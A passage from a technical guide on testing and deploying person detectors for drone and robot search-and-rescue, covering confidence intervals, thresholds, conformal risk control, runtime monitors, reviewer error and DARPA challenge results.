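A recall figure is of little use without its false-alarm rate. At a target of 0.5, the earlier run seems better by 7.5 points of recall, but it also raised almost twice as many false alarms. When the two runs raised about the same number, 1.70 and 1.68 per frame, their recall was almost equal. The software differed between the runs, but the main difference in these results seems to be the threshold each run ended up with.

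A developer could instead adjust the threshold on the test images until the detector raised exactly 0.5 false alarms per frame. With the threshold set this way, YOLO11n's recall was 36.9 per cent. This is a fair way to compare two detectors at the same false-alarm rate, but it does not predict performance in the field, where a team cannot make that adjustment.

### Computing the interval over locations

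To calculate an interval over 15 locations with the bootstrap method, a program draws 15 at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and works out the recall for all the people in that draw. It repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

YOLO11n's recall of 45.1 per cent had an interval of 38.0 to 61.0. If the 3,091 people had counted as separate trials, the interval would have been about 43.3 to 46.9. But people at one location share the same terrain and light, and often the same camera and style of clothing, so for judging performance at a new location they provide about as much information as 70 independent people would. Vinaykumar and Kamasani drew images instead of locations for the intervals in AegisBench, so those intervals may be too narrow for a team that plans to search somewhere new.

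Resampling three test locations with replacement gives only ten different samples, so a confidence interval based on them is hardly worth calculating. The developer should instead report the result for each location separately.

### A second network that checks 16 crops

A drone's small computer may score a hidden person just below the threshold. The second network, on the ground, may recover such people because it rescores YOLO11n's 16 best crops, including some that scored below the threshold. It has 842,000 parameters and its own threshold, which Venkat and Anjali also set on the validation location and then froze.

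| Method | Recall, target 0.5 | False alarms per frame | Recall, target 1.0 | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, all marks | 45.1% | 0.87 | 53.1% | 1.68 |
| YOLO11n, 16 best marks | 44.9% | 0.86 | 52.5% | 1.63 |
| Same 16, scored by the second network | 53.7% | 0.64 | 61.6% | 1.15 |
| Same 16, second network trained on shuffled labels | 6.6% | 1.04 | 9.4% | 1.50 |

Limiting YOLO11n to 16 marks changed almost nothing, so the improvement in the third row comes from the new scores. For the last row, the second network was trained with the labels for hits and misses shuffled, so it could not learn to tell them apart. Its poor recall shows that the network trained with the correct labels had learned something about people.

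A difficult location lowers both figures, so 44.9 and 53.7 per cent should be compared by subtracting one from the other within each draw of locations, not by their separate intervals, which overlap widely. The subtraction removes much of the shared variation. This paired calculation gave a gain of 8.8 percentage points, with an interval of 2.4 to 12.5. The change in false alarms was −0.22 per frame, with an interval of −0.75 to +0.30, so the second network may have raised or lowered them. At the 0.5 target, false alarms fell at only 6 of the 15 locations.

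The gain in recall is promising, but it comes from one run. Venkat and Anjali added the paired calculation after seeing the results, and nobody has repeated it. One location, with 1,312 of the 3,091 people, contributed about half of the gain. When they put the second network behind their own small detector, recall did not improve (47.5 per cent before and 46.7 after), although false alarms fell by more than half. Teams that want to add such a check should therefore test it with the detector they plan to fly.

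### How many trials a claim needs

If trials are independent, a detector with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding all *n* volunteers in a test. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, that chance is 0.0485. So 59 independent trials without a miss support a miss rate below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the detector misses one volunteer, the same conclusion requires 93 trials.

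| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team must set the number of trials beforehand. If it keeps adding trials until the detector passes, it will accept too many bad detectors. Each operating condition also needs its own trials, because 59 successes at noon are not evidence of how the detector performs at dusk. The table is not useful for a detector that finds about half of the people, so the team should measure recall instead. About 96 independent trials would give an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

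Far fewer trials can show that a claim is false. If a supplier claims a recall of 0.90 and the detector misses five of 14 hidden volunteers, the claim is probably wrong for that terrain, because a detector with that recall would miss at least five in fewer than one in 100 such tests.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector that finds nobody. In the worst simulated darkness in AegisBench, three detectors found none of the 337 people in the HERIDAL test images. The bootstrap interval was 0 to 0, because resampling a list of failures gives only failures. But a detector with a true recall of 0.9 per cent would still miss all 337 people about 5 per cent of the time if each detection were independent, so the test cannot rule out a recall that low. The 337 people appeared in only 101 photographs, and if each photograph counts as one trial, the upper limit on recall rises to about 3 per cent,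 which is still as bad as zero for a search team.

Measuring a detector's false alarm rate requires enough frames of empty ground. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent empty frames, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per frame. With 60 frames, that is a rate of 0.05, or about 12 false alarms on the example flight.

Successive video frames are not independent, as the earlier calculation for repeated frames showed, so two seconds of video of one volunteer under a bush cannot supply the 59 trials. When each person appears in *m* frames, a common correction is

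effective number of trials = number of frames / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same person, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.8, 600 frames of ten volunteers, 60 of each, give about as much information as 12 independent trials.

It is simpler to count each pass over one hidden person as one trial, with a single result of found or missed. Between trials, the volunteer should move to a new hiding place and change posture and clothes. Someone other than the pilot should choose the place, so that the pilot does not slow down over it. The team should spread the 59 hiding places over several sites, because a result from one valley applies only to valleys like it.

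### A still person in earth-coloured clothes

Venkat and Anjali ran the clothing test described earlier at a site that appeared in none of their networks' training data. A mark counted only if it lay within 25 centimetres of the person's true position. The table lists the clips filmed from 60 metres and above in which the person wore earth-coloured clothes.

| Ordinary clothes | Frames |
|---|---|
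| Lying in the open, from 117 m | 51 |
| Sitting at a tree, from 90 m | 44 |
| Half under the canopy, from 60 m | 64 |

The company's own detector included the person among its 16 highest-scoring detections in 0 to 1 per cent of these frames, compared with 0 to 7.5 per cent for the best version of YOLO11n. These percentages are upper limits on recall at any threshold that reports 16 or fewer detections per frame.

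Even with the bright vest, neither detector found the person in more than a third of frames from 117 metres. The test does not show how much the clothes alone mattered, because the pose and the cover changed along with the height. A better test would film the same person in the same pose from every height, then change the clothes, and then add the branches.

If each hiding place counts as one trial, the 159 frames of a person in ordinary clothes amount to three trials. The detector missed the person in all three, but even if the trials were independent, its true detection rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. The result is therefore too uncertain to use as an estimate, but it is a warning, and it agrees with the detector's misses in the Wu-Murad search. Search teams most need to know how well a detector finds a still person in dull clothes, and few published tests report this case separately.

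### The NIST and ASTM test methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for emergency robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them. According to NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, the project has developed more than 50 test methods, of which more than 20 have become standards. The tests measure what a robot can do but set no pass mark, so each rescue organisation has to choose its own.

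Each NIST test method has apparatus that anyone can build cheaply, a script for the operator and a way to score the result, such as ten successful repetitions in a row. Ten successes in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, and thirty give the same confidence that it is below 10 per cent.

The test closest to object recognition measures visual acuity with Landolt rings, which are circles with a gap in one of eight directions, like those on an optician's chart. In the version shown in NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022), five nested rings have gaps from 38 millimetres down to 1.3, and the chart repeats the pattern 30 times. The operator looks at the robot's video and reports the direction of each gap. The smallest ring the operator can read shows how much detail remains after the lens, the video compression and the radio link.

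The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Sensing* (2024), covers acuity as displayed to an operator "or vision algorithm", so a program may read the rings too. It also allows testers to put a chart on an object the robot has to reach, or to use one while the robot is moving or near the limit of its radio range. In these tests they can require, for example, 80 per cent of the acuity the robot reached in the basic test.

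ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists the status of each method. These methods bear most directly on seeing and identifying objects.

| Test | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visual acuity | Smallest detail visible through the robot's camera | Published, with a revision proposed |
| Search tasks for ground robots | Moving through difficult terrain and inspecting objects | Published |
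| Thermal image acuity | Smallest warm target visible, near and far | Draft |
| Visual dynamic range | Detail in bright and dark areas | Draft |
| Video latency | Delay in the picture | Draft |
| Visual image acuity for drones | Smallest detail visible at the control station | Draft |
| Flying in open test lanes | Whether pilot and drone can identify objects on or near the ground | Draft |

The only published test written specifically for drones measures endurance. NFPA 2400, a US standard for public-safety drones, already uses ten of the draft drone tests, but to measure the operator's skill.

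NIST's *Aerial Test Methods* (2021) includes a broader camera test that is no longer on ASTM's list. A hovering drone reads panels from three distances. The panels have rings, colours, hazard labels, number plates, moving targets, warm targets and everyday objects. The tester records whether the light is below 1 lux, above 300 or above 1,000, so the results can show how performance changes in the dark. But the form has only four everyday objects, so naming all four correctly is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent.

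None of these methods measures how often a detector finds a half-buried person or marks a rock by mistake. They use targets that stand out from their background, and the operator knows there is something to find. A camera can pass the acuity test and send a sharp picture of a muddy casualty to a detector that was never trained on such pictures.

The acuity chart still helps separate camera and radio link failures from detector failures. If the operator can't read the rings over the radio link, the team should fix the camera or the link before blaming the detector. But the chart needs to suit the distance. From 100 metres, one pixel of the example camera covers 40 millimetres of ground, more than the largest gap on the chart, so a survey drone would need much bigger rings.

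### Figures to demand from a supplier

The buyer should ask for the figures below in writing and treat any condition without a figure as untested. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend several of these figures, including separate results for each condition and results from a full retest after any attempt to fix a weakness.

| Figure | What to check |
|---|---|
| Recall and false alarms per frame in each operating condition | All at one frozen threshold, with no average in place of the separate results |
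| Target and actual false-alarm rates at each test location | The worst location as well as the average |
| Numbers of test locations, people and separate passes | Whether the supplier calculated the intervals over locations or over frames |
| Split between training, validation and test images | No shared locations, and no exact, resized or recompressed copies |
| Share of test frames without people | Close to that of a real search |
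| Average precision, or recall at several thresholds | Whether a lower threshold would find more people |
| Separate recall for still, lying and partly hidden people, for dull clothing and for children | How many independent trials support each figure |
| Flying height, camera angle, image size and size of a person in pixels | A match with the team's own flights |
| Rule for counting a mark as correct | The overlap or distance required |
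| Results on real footage next to any on simulated images | Whether the real footage covers the same conditions |
| Separate alerts per minute of video | Whether the supplier counts a rock that appears in 20 frames once or 20 times |
| Complete results for the version on sale | New results for every condition after each update |

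## Setting thresholds, warnings and human review during a search

Even a detector with good test results will mostly report rocks and branches on a real search, because very few of the images show the missing person. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 images and the person appears in five of them. With a recall of 0.8 and 0.1 false alarms per image, the detector marks the person in four images and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only one mark in 251 is correct, and at ten seconds per mark, a reviewer needs about 2 hours and 47 minutes to check all 1,004.

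If the detector missed the person in all five frames, the reviewer would have 1,000 marks to check instead of 1,004, so nobody could tell from the workload that it had missed someone.

### What an extra false alarm buys

The next table follows the same 10,000 frames at three thresholds.

| Invented example | Frames of the person marked | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 2 of 5 | 100 | 17 minutes |
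| Middle threshold | 4 of 5 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Low threshold | 5 of 5 | 10,000 | 28 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 450 false alarms for each extra frame found that shows the person. Lowering it again adds 9,000 false alarms for a single extra frame, and the review then takes as long as looking at every frame without a detector. A team willing to check up to 1,000 false alarms to gain one more frame should choose the middle threshold.

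Reviewer time also limits how many false alarms are acceptable. One person can check 1,080 marks in three hours, which allows about 0.1 false alarms per frame. If the review happens after landing, software can sort the marks by score so that reviewers check the most likely ones first, and a second shift can continue down the list. A live search needs a fixed threshold because marks arrive faster than anyone can sort them.

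Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use almost the same rule as the earlier one for deciding which boxes are worth checking. If λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and *p* the probability that a box shows a real object, the detector should report the box when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1,000, that means any box with at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being right.

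Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and this choice usually implies a far lower λ. The formula of Taylor and colleagues gives this λ as 2/F1 − 1, or about 1.8 on their driving images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also chose their thresholds by F1. Their Faster R-CNN had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.879 on clear SARD images, so their choice of threshold amounted to counting a missed casualty as about 1.2 false alarms. A rescue team that keeps a supplier's default threshold may unknowingly accept a similar weighting.

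A detector's score is not the probability *p*, so a developer has to convert it by measuring the share of boxes near each score that were correct on validation images. That share also depends on how rare people are. Suppose the validation set has one person for every two images, and half the boxes scoring about 0.3 are correct. In the example search, people are 1,000 times rarer. If lookalikes are as common as before, the odds that a box with the same score is correct fall from even to 1:1,000. At a λ of 1,000, that box only just qualifies.

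The conversion can also fail in bad weather. In real fog, Taylor and colleagues' model gave some boxes about a 9 per cent chance of being correct, but 17 per cent of those boxes were correct, so the model rejected some that were worth keeping.

### Merging repeated marks

In one test described earlier, a detector with a second network behind it raised 0.64 false alarms per frame. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* converts this to about 77 per minute for one drone at two frames per second. At ten seconds each, the false alarms from one minute of flight would take almost 13 minutes to review.

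Many of those marks are repeats. At 10 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, a rock stays in the example camera's view for 12 seconds, or 24 frames. If the detector marked each rock in all 24 frames, the 77 marks would come from about three rocks, which a reviewer could dismiss in half a minute. If it marked each rock in only some of those frames, there would be fewer repeats to merge.

Software merges repeated marks by using the drone's position and the camera's direction to work out where each mark lies on the ground. It groups marks within a few metres of each other and shows the reviewer one alert per group. Poor position data can produce several alerts for one rock. If the grouping distance is too wide, the software can group a person with the boulder they are sheltering behind, so the reviewer should be able to open every picture in the group.

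Some systems also use earlier frames to decide what to report. In thermal tests in the same paper, this reduced false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, with no clear change in recall. Over forest, though, a person may be visible through a gap in the leaves for only one frame, which a rule requiring several sightings would discard.

### Setting a threshold from a target miss rate

With conformal risk control, the team first chooses the share of people it is prepared to miss, and the method then finds the highest threshold that keeps misses within that share. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the first step of a method that also corrects the position and label of each box.

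Suppose a team wants to miss at most 10 per cent of the people in its images.

1. It collects 99 calibration images, each showing one person, that played no part in training.
2. It runs the detector and notes the best score of any box on each person.
3. It raises the threshold as far as it can while (misses + 1) / (99 + 1) stays at or below 0.10.

The detector may miss at most nine of the 99 people, so the threshold equals the tenth-lowest score. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next person, whom the drone has not yet photographed, as a miss. If images show several people, the share of people missed in each image replaces the count of misses.

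The method works because the next person's score is equally likely to hold any place when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, provided all 100 people come from the same source. The detector misses that person only if their score is among the lowest ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 100.

The 10 per cent is an average over many possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 16 per cent. A team that wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10 per cent can allow only four misses rather than nine.

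Conformal risk control does not limit false alarms, and it cannot recover people the detector draws no box around. In the road tests of Taylor and colleagues, 11 to 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even at a score threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could have met a 10 per cent target for missed objects.

### When smoke or a new valley breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the odds of any result. Smoke breaks this condition because it lowers the new person's score but not the 99 calibration scores, which makes that person much more likely to rank among the lowest ten. A new valley can have the same effect if people there wear duller clothes or lie under thicker brush. Ninety-nine frames of one volunteer also fail the condition because they resemble each other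 far more than they resemble the next casualty.

In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, a YOLOv11 threshold that missed 11 per cent of people in clear SARD images missed 61 per cent in simulated smoke.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on real road photographs, with a limit of 20 per cent on the share of objects missed. A single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. With separate thresholds, the share missed was about 19 per cent in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects, and getting back to 20 per cent produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At that rate, the 250 photographs of the example flight would take 30 to 81 hours to review, so the detector would no longer save any work, even though the guarantee would hold.

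Separate thresholds also require the drone to detect which condition it is in. The researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera picture were not reliable enough.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a different guarantee, a limit on the share of a car detector's reports that are wrong. They chose thresholds for lidar detectors in one condition and used them unchanged in another. With the limit at 10 per cent, thresholds chosen at short range and in clear weather often let the share of wrong reports exceed it at long range and in rain. A standard measure of how well the scores separate right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem.

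Some transferred thresholds met the limit of 1 per cent, but they discarded at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. A search detector could likewise stay within its false-alarm limit in smoke because it had almost stopped reporting people.

These verdicts assume that frames are independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, and all five were passes at the 10 per cent limit. The evidence against transferring thresholds is therefore suggestive, and the evidence that a transfer is safe is even weaker.

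One proposed fix gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, a 2026 paper on medical scans, cautions that this may not be enough, because the link between an image's appearance and its correct label can change too. Smoke can do this by making a person look like bare ground. A rescue team without labelled images from the day's conditions should treat a conformal threshold as a sensible starting point, not a guarantee.

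### Light and contrast readings

Operators cannot rely on a detector to signal that it has stopped finding people, so the warning has to come from another measurement. *TRIM*, a 2026 paper on monitoring lidar detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate box at all, so there may be no low score to flag.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish checks on operating conditions, checks for unfamiliar images and checks for the detector's own errors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They propose the scheme for safety-critical machine learning in general and demonstrate it on finding a runway during landing.

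Light is the easiest condition to check, but each detector needs its own minimum light level. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated a cut in light to a third, Faster R-CNN still found 45 per cent of the people in HERIDAL, while YOLOv11 found 5 per cent and RT-DETR found none. A minimum suited to Faster R-CNN would let a drone using either of the other two keep searching after its detector had practically stopped working.

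The brightness of the finished picture is a poor measure of the light in a scene, because automatic exposure brightens dark scenes. The software should also read the exposure time and amplification, or use a separate light sensor. It should check each tile of the picture too, because a sunlit ridge can raise the average brightness enough to hide a very dark gully.

Software can measure contrast as the standard deviation of pixel brightness. Low contrast is a reason to look at the pictures, but recall can't be calculated from it, as the gap between smoke and dust in AegisBench showed. Fresh snow also has low contrast, even in clear air.

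### Warnings about unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution score measures how much a new image differs from the training images. One common version stores a list of numbers from inside the detector for each training image, then measures the distance from the new image's list to the fifth-nearest stored list. A large distance triggers the warning.

A detector may work well on an unfamiliar orange rock face and still miss a curled-up person on familiar grass. Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity scores as at best a rough guide to actual errors.

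Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested several monitors that withhold images that seem unsafe. Without a monitor, their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a test set of everyday photographs. They then set each monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and calculated this recall again on the images it accepted. Three monitors based on out-of-distribution scores raised recall only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent, so they gave almost no useful warning of missed people.

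The researchers' own monitor, which was trained on examples of the detector's misses, reached 84.5 per cent. It compares the detector's representation of an image with one from a second, general-purpose network. Training makes the two representations similar when the detector has found everyone and different when it has missed someone, so a mismatch serves as a warning.

The advantage shrank in unfamiliar conditions. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images was 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best of the three older scores. The detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor had passed as safe.

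The monitor removed difficult images from the count, so these percentages do not show that the detector found more people. Someone would still have to search the removed images. All the test photographs also contained people, whereas nearly every image from a real search contains none. A buyer should therefore ask how many frames the monitor flags on an ordinary hillside, and what share of the people the detector misses are in those frames.

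### Placing a known person in view

Placing a volunteer at a known position tests the whole detection process, from the light on the ground to the mark on the reviewer's screen. Before the flight, the volunteer lies down in the search area, wearing clothes like the missing person's. On each pass, software checks for a mark at the volunteer's position.

Suppose a working detector has a 0.80 chance of marking the volunteer, a failing one has a 0.05 chance, and the team considers the two equally likely. A miss then raises the probability that the detector is failing from 0.50 to 0.83, while a mark lowers it to 0.06. Testing with a volunteer in an open field reveals little about how well the detector finds someone under a bush, so a second volunteer should lie under cover. Because even a working detector will often miss the hidden volunteer, that result is more useful for estimating recall than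 for raising an alarm.

Ground searchers who carry satellite trackers can provide the same check without extra work. In the Wu-Murad search, comparing the detector's marks with the searchers' positions could have exposed its misses without anyone looking through the images.

A dummy can replace the volunteer when checking detection with a colour camera. If the camera is thermal, the dummy needs a heat source, because otherwise the check will test whether the detector finds a cold object rather than a warm person.

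### What human reviewers miss

People also become less reliable when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. After a long run of pictures without a target, people give up on each one sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

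In the example search, correct marks are even rarer, at one in 251. If reviewers rejected 30 per cent of the correct marks, a detector recall of 0.80 would become a combined recall of 0.56. The actual combined recall could be higher, because a mark shows the reviewer where to look and the volunteers had no such help. The drone-image experiment with NOMAD frames does not show how often reviewers would reject correct marks in a search, because its participants knew that every frame contained a person.

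Some of these misses happen because people accidentally give the wrong response. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could change their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe's group, with simulated luggage X-rays, still found many misses when people had this option. A button for correcting the last answer is worth having, but it will not solve the problem on its own.

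Airport security staff also look for things that rarely appear, and their X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. A search team can similarly mix pictures of hidden volunteers into the review queue. Reviewers then see people more often, and the team can measure how many of the test pictures they wrongly reject. The software must label each test picture as soon as the reviewer has answered, so that nobody sends out a ground party in response.

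Reviewers can also trust the software too much. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Rating a scan differs from searching a hillside, but a reviewer who trusts the detector may similarly glance at an unmarked frame and move on.

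Reviewers can just as easily get into the habit of rejecting every mark. A reviewer who rejected all 1,004 marks without looking would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy is therefore a useless measure of a reviewer's work, and the team should instead count how many of the inserted volunteers each person accepts.

### Sampling the unmarked images

Since a silent failure leaves the missed person in a frame without marks, some reviewers have to look at unmarked frames too.

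Checking a small random sample of frames is a good way to find bad images. If a tenth of the frames are too dark or smoky to search, a random sample of 30 takes five minutes to check and has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The same sample is a poor way to find the missing person. In the example, about 9,000 frames have no mark. If all five frames of the person are among them, a sample of 300 has a 16 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewers would have to open about 45 per cent of the unmarked frames, which takes over 11 hours.

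The zero-failure bound that Patel and Jung use for test data supports the same warning. If reviewers find no missed person in 300 random frames, up to about 1 per cent of the unmarked frames could still contain one. That is 90 frames, and the person may appear in only five. The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every person visible in the frames they check, and it applies only to that flight.

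It makes sense to review a few random frames from every flight line, then spend the remaining time on frames where a miss is most likely to matter. These are frames of ground with a high probability of containing the person, and frames from places where the light reading was close to the detector's limit. If the random sample shows a searcher the detector missed, the team should stop relying on the detector for that part of the flight.

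### Recording what the flight searched

A drone's track on a map shows only where it flew, but people can easily mistake it for the area searched. The mission log should therefore record the conditions and the review for each stretch of the flight.

| Invented log entry | Conditions | Volunteer check | Review | Status on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ridge, 16:00 | Light within tested range | Marked | Marked frames and a random sample | Searched, probability of detection 0.36 |
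| Lower slope, 16:30 | Patchy smoke | Missed | Two people viewed every frame | Searched by eye, with a separate estimate |
| Gully, 17:40 | Light below the detector's limit | Missed | Marked frames only | Not searched |

The log should also record the detector version, the threshold, the flying height and any photographs lost in transmission. If the original images are stored with the log, another team can later run a different detector on them or look through them by eye.

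Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend against using a detector as the main search method in conditions where its recall is close to zero. On the map, this means entering a probability of detection of zero, so that finding nothing in the gully does not lower its share of the probability.

Suppose a sector has a 0.40 probability of containing the person, spread evenly, and the light fails after the drone has covered 60 per cent of it. The probability of detection is 0.36 in the part flown by daylight and zero in the rest. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the person is in the daylight part falls to 0.17, while the probability for the smaller dark part rises to 0.18. If the team logged the whole sector as searched at 0.36, it would give the dark part only 0.12 and might send its next party elsewhere.

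The gully should stay marked as not searched until a ground party has walked it or a drone has flown over it again in light that suits the detector.

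## Results from trial courses and real searches

The organisers of a trial course know where every casualty is, so they can count the ones a robot misses. After a real search, people usually learn of a miss only if someone later finds the person by other means. Most of the figures on how often complete robot systems fail therefore come from competitions, although the casualties there are actors and manikins in places the organisers chose.

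### Forty objects underground

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Subterranean Challenge in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern, a former limestone mine in Kentucky. Each team had one hour to find 40 objects with its robots. The objects included heated manikins that stood in for survivors, and clues such as backpacks, helmets, ropes and mobile phones. A team scored a point for each object it named correctly and located to within 5 metres. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied on 23 points, and CERBERUS won on the tie-break.

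Even the best teams failed to score on 17 of the 40 objects, but some of these misses may not have been recognition errors. A robot may never have entered the right passage, or it may have recognised an object but reported the wrong location. Satellite positioning does not work underground, so the robot has to keep track of its own movements. An error of 1 per cent over 600 metres puts an object 6 metres from its true position, which is too far to score.

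False alarms also lowered scores, because DARPA limited the number of reports each team could send. With a limit of 50 reports, a team that got half of them right could score at most 25 points, however many objects its detector had marked. One person on each team supervised the robots and could discard doubtful marks before they used up a report. A search manager faces a similar limit, because only a few ground parties are available to check what a drone has marked.

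### Findings that no sensor made

In DARPA's Triage Challenge, which ran from 2024 to 2026, robots had to find and assess casualties so that medics would know whom to treat first. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed scores for Team Chiron, a Carnegie Mellon entry that came fourth of 11 in the first round. The team's three four-legged robots and two drones worked in fog, dust and noise, and some casualties lay under debris or inside vehicles.

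The team could earn up to 12 points per casualty. Severe bleeding and breathing trouble were worth up to 4 points each if the team reported them quickly, and injuries and alertness were worth up to 2 each. The table compares the team's separate detectors for blood, wounds, speech and so on with the same detectors plus a reasoning program.

| | Detectors alone | With the reasoning program |
|---|---|---|
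| Points, run with 11 casualties | 25 of 132 | 61 of 132 |
| Points, run with 9 casualties | 16 of 108 | 45 of 108 |
| Findings reported, of 180 possible | 55 | 171 |
| Findings correct, of 180 possible | 25 | 96 |

The detectors alone earned no points for 10 of the 20 casualties. The reasoning program, a Bayesian network, inferred what the detectors missed, using probabilities that the team set after interviewing three emergency-medicine experts. For example, if a detector reports an amputated leg, the network assigns severe bleeding a probability between 0.8 and 0.95.

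Most of the added findings are therefore deductions rather than observations. The detectors never reported on head injuries, yet the network gave an answer for 19 casualties and was right about 15. If most of the casualties had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" would also have done well. Rusiecki and colleagues compare their system with random guessing, which is easier to beat than a program that always gives the most common answer.

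The scoring also encouraged guessing, because wrong answers and blanks both earned zero points. In a real disaster, a blank field prompts a medic to check, but a wrong "no severe bleeding" may send the medic to someone else first. The medic's screen should therefore show which findings came from a sensor and which the software inferred.

The robots never located one casualty, so the network could not help that person. The published scores also leave out a third run because hardware failed before the robots set off. A buyer should ask how often this happens, since such failures also prevent robots from finding casualties.

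### Bleeding and pulse in the Pennsylvania system

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entries for the first two years of the same competition. In the second year, DARPA enlarged the course, added casualties and made the teams work at night.

A drone flew over the course first. Its detector marked people in colour images by day and thermal images by night, and software calculated each mark's position on the ground. Wheeled robots then approached the casualties to examine them. The software treated any new mark within 2 metres of a known casualty as the same person. That rule can merge two people lying side by side, which is a serious risk after an explosion in a crowd, because a robot sent to that point might examine only one of them.

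The team compared three methods of identifying injuries in images of volunteers and manikins with make-up wounds. The first was a small vision-language model prompted with yes-or-no questions. The second was a classifier built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. The third used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, to find "wound", "blood" and "amputation", and then matched each detection to a body part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the team's validation images.

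| Finding | Vision-language model | DINOv3 classifier | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| Head injury | 79.1 | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| Torso injury | 74.6 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| Arm injury | 68.7 | 55.3 | 54.0 |
| Leg injury | 64.2 | 35.6 | 48.2 |

Severe bleeding is one of the most urgent things a triage robot can report, but the best method for detecting it was right 50.5 per cent of the time. A coin toss would be right about half the time, and always giving the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time. The result is therefore no evidence that the classifier can recognise severe bleeding. Team Chiron's detectors did no better, with six correct answers in 12 attempts.

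For each finding, the team then used the method that had scored best on it. This was sensible, but the winning scores are probably a little too high because the team used the same images to choose each method and to measure it.

The errors in the pulse readings were harder to notice. In the first year the team used MTTS-CAN, a published neural network that estimates heart rate from video of a person's skin. Its estimates often looked reasonable compared with readings from the volunteer's chest belt, so the team deployed it. Further analysis suggested that it returned about 72 to 78 beats per minute regardless of the true rate.

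A low average error can hide this fault. Suppose five rested volunteers have pulses of 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. A program that always reports 75 is wrong by only 6 beats on average. A casualty who has lost a lot of blood may have a pulse of 130, and the program would still report 75, which looks healthy. Testing a volunteer who had just sprinted up some stairs would have exposed the problem. Any test of a sensor that returns a number needs to include people at both ends of the range, as a test of a detector needs to include people who are lying down.

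The network also returned average breathing rates. In the first year the robots measured breathing mainly by radar, which worked when it faced the front of the chest. When the radar gave no result, the system reported the network's figure instead, which put a believable number where a medic could otherwise have noticed a missing measurement.

For the second year, the team switched to a different radar to measure the pulse, partly because the course was dark and the network needed ten seconds of usable video. Movement can mask the heartbeat in the radar signal, so the robot asked casualties over a loudspeaker to keep still. To measure breathing, the team used a thermal camera that tracked warm air around the nose. Its readings matched those of a chest sensor about 90 per cent of the time when skin and breath differed from the surrounding air by at least 5 °F (about 3 °C). This method fails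 when the air is close to body temperature or the face is out of view.

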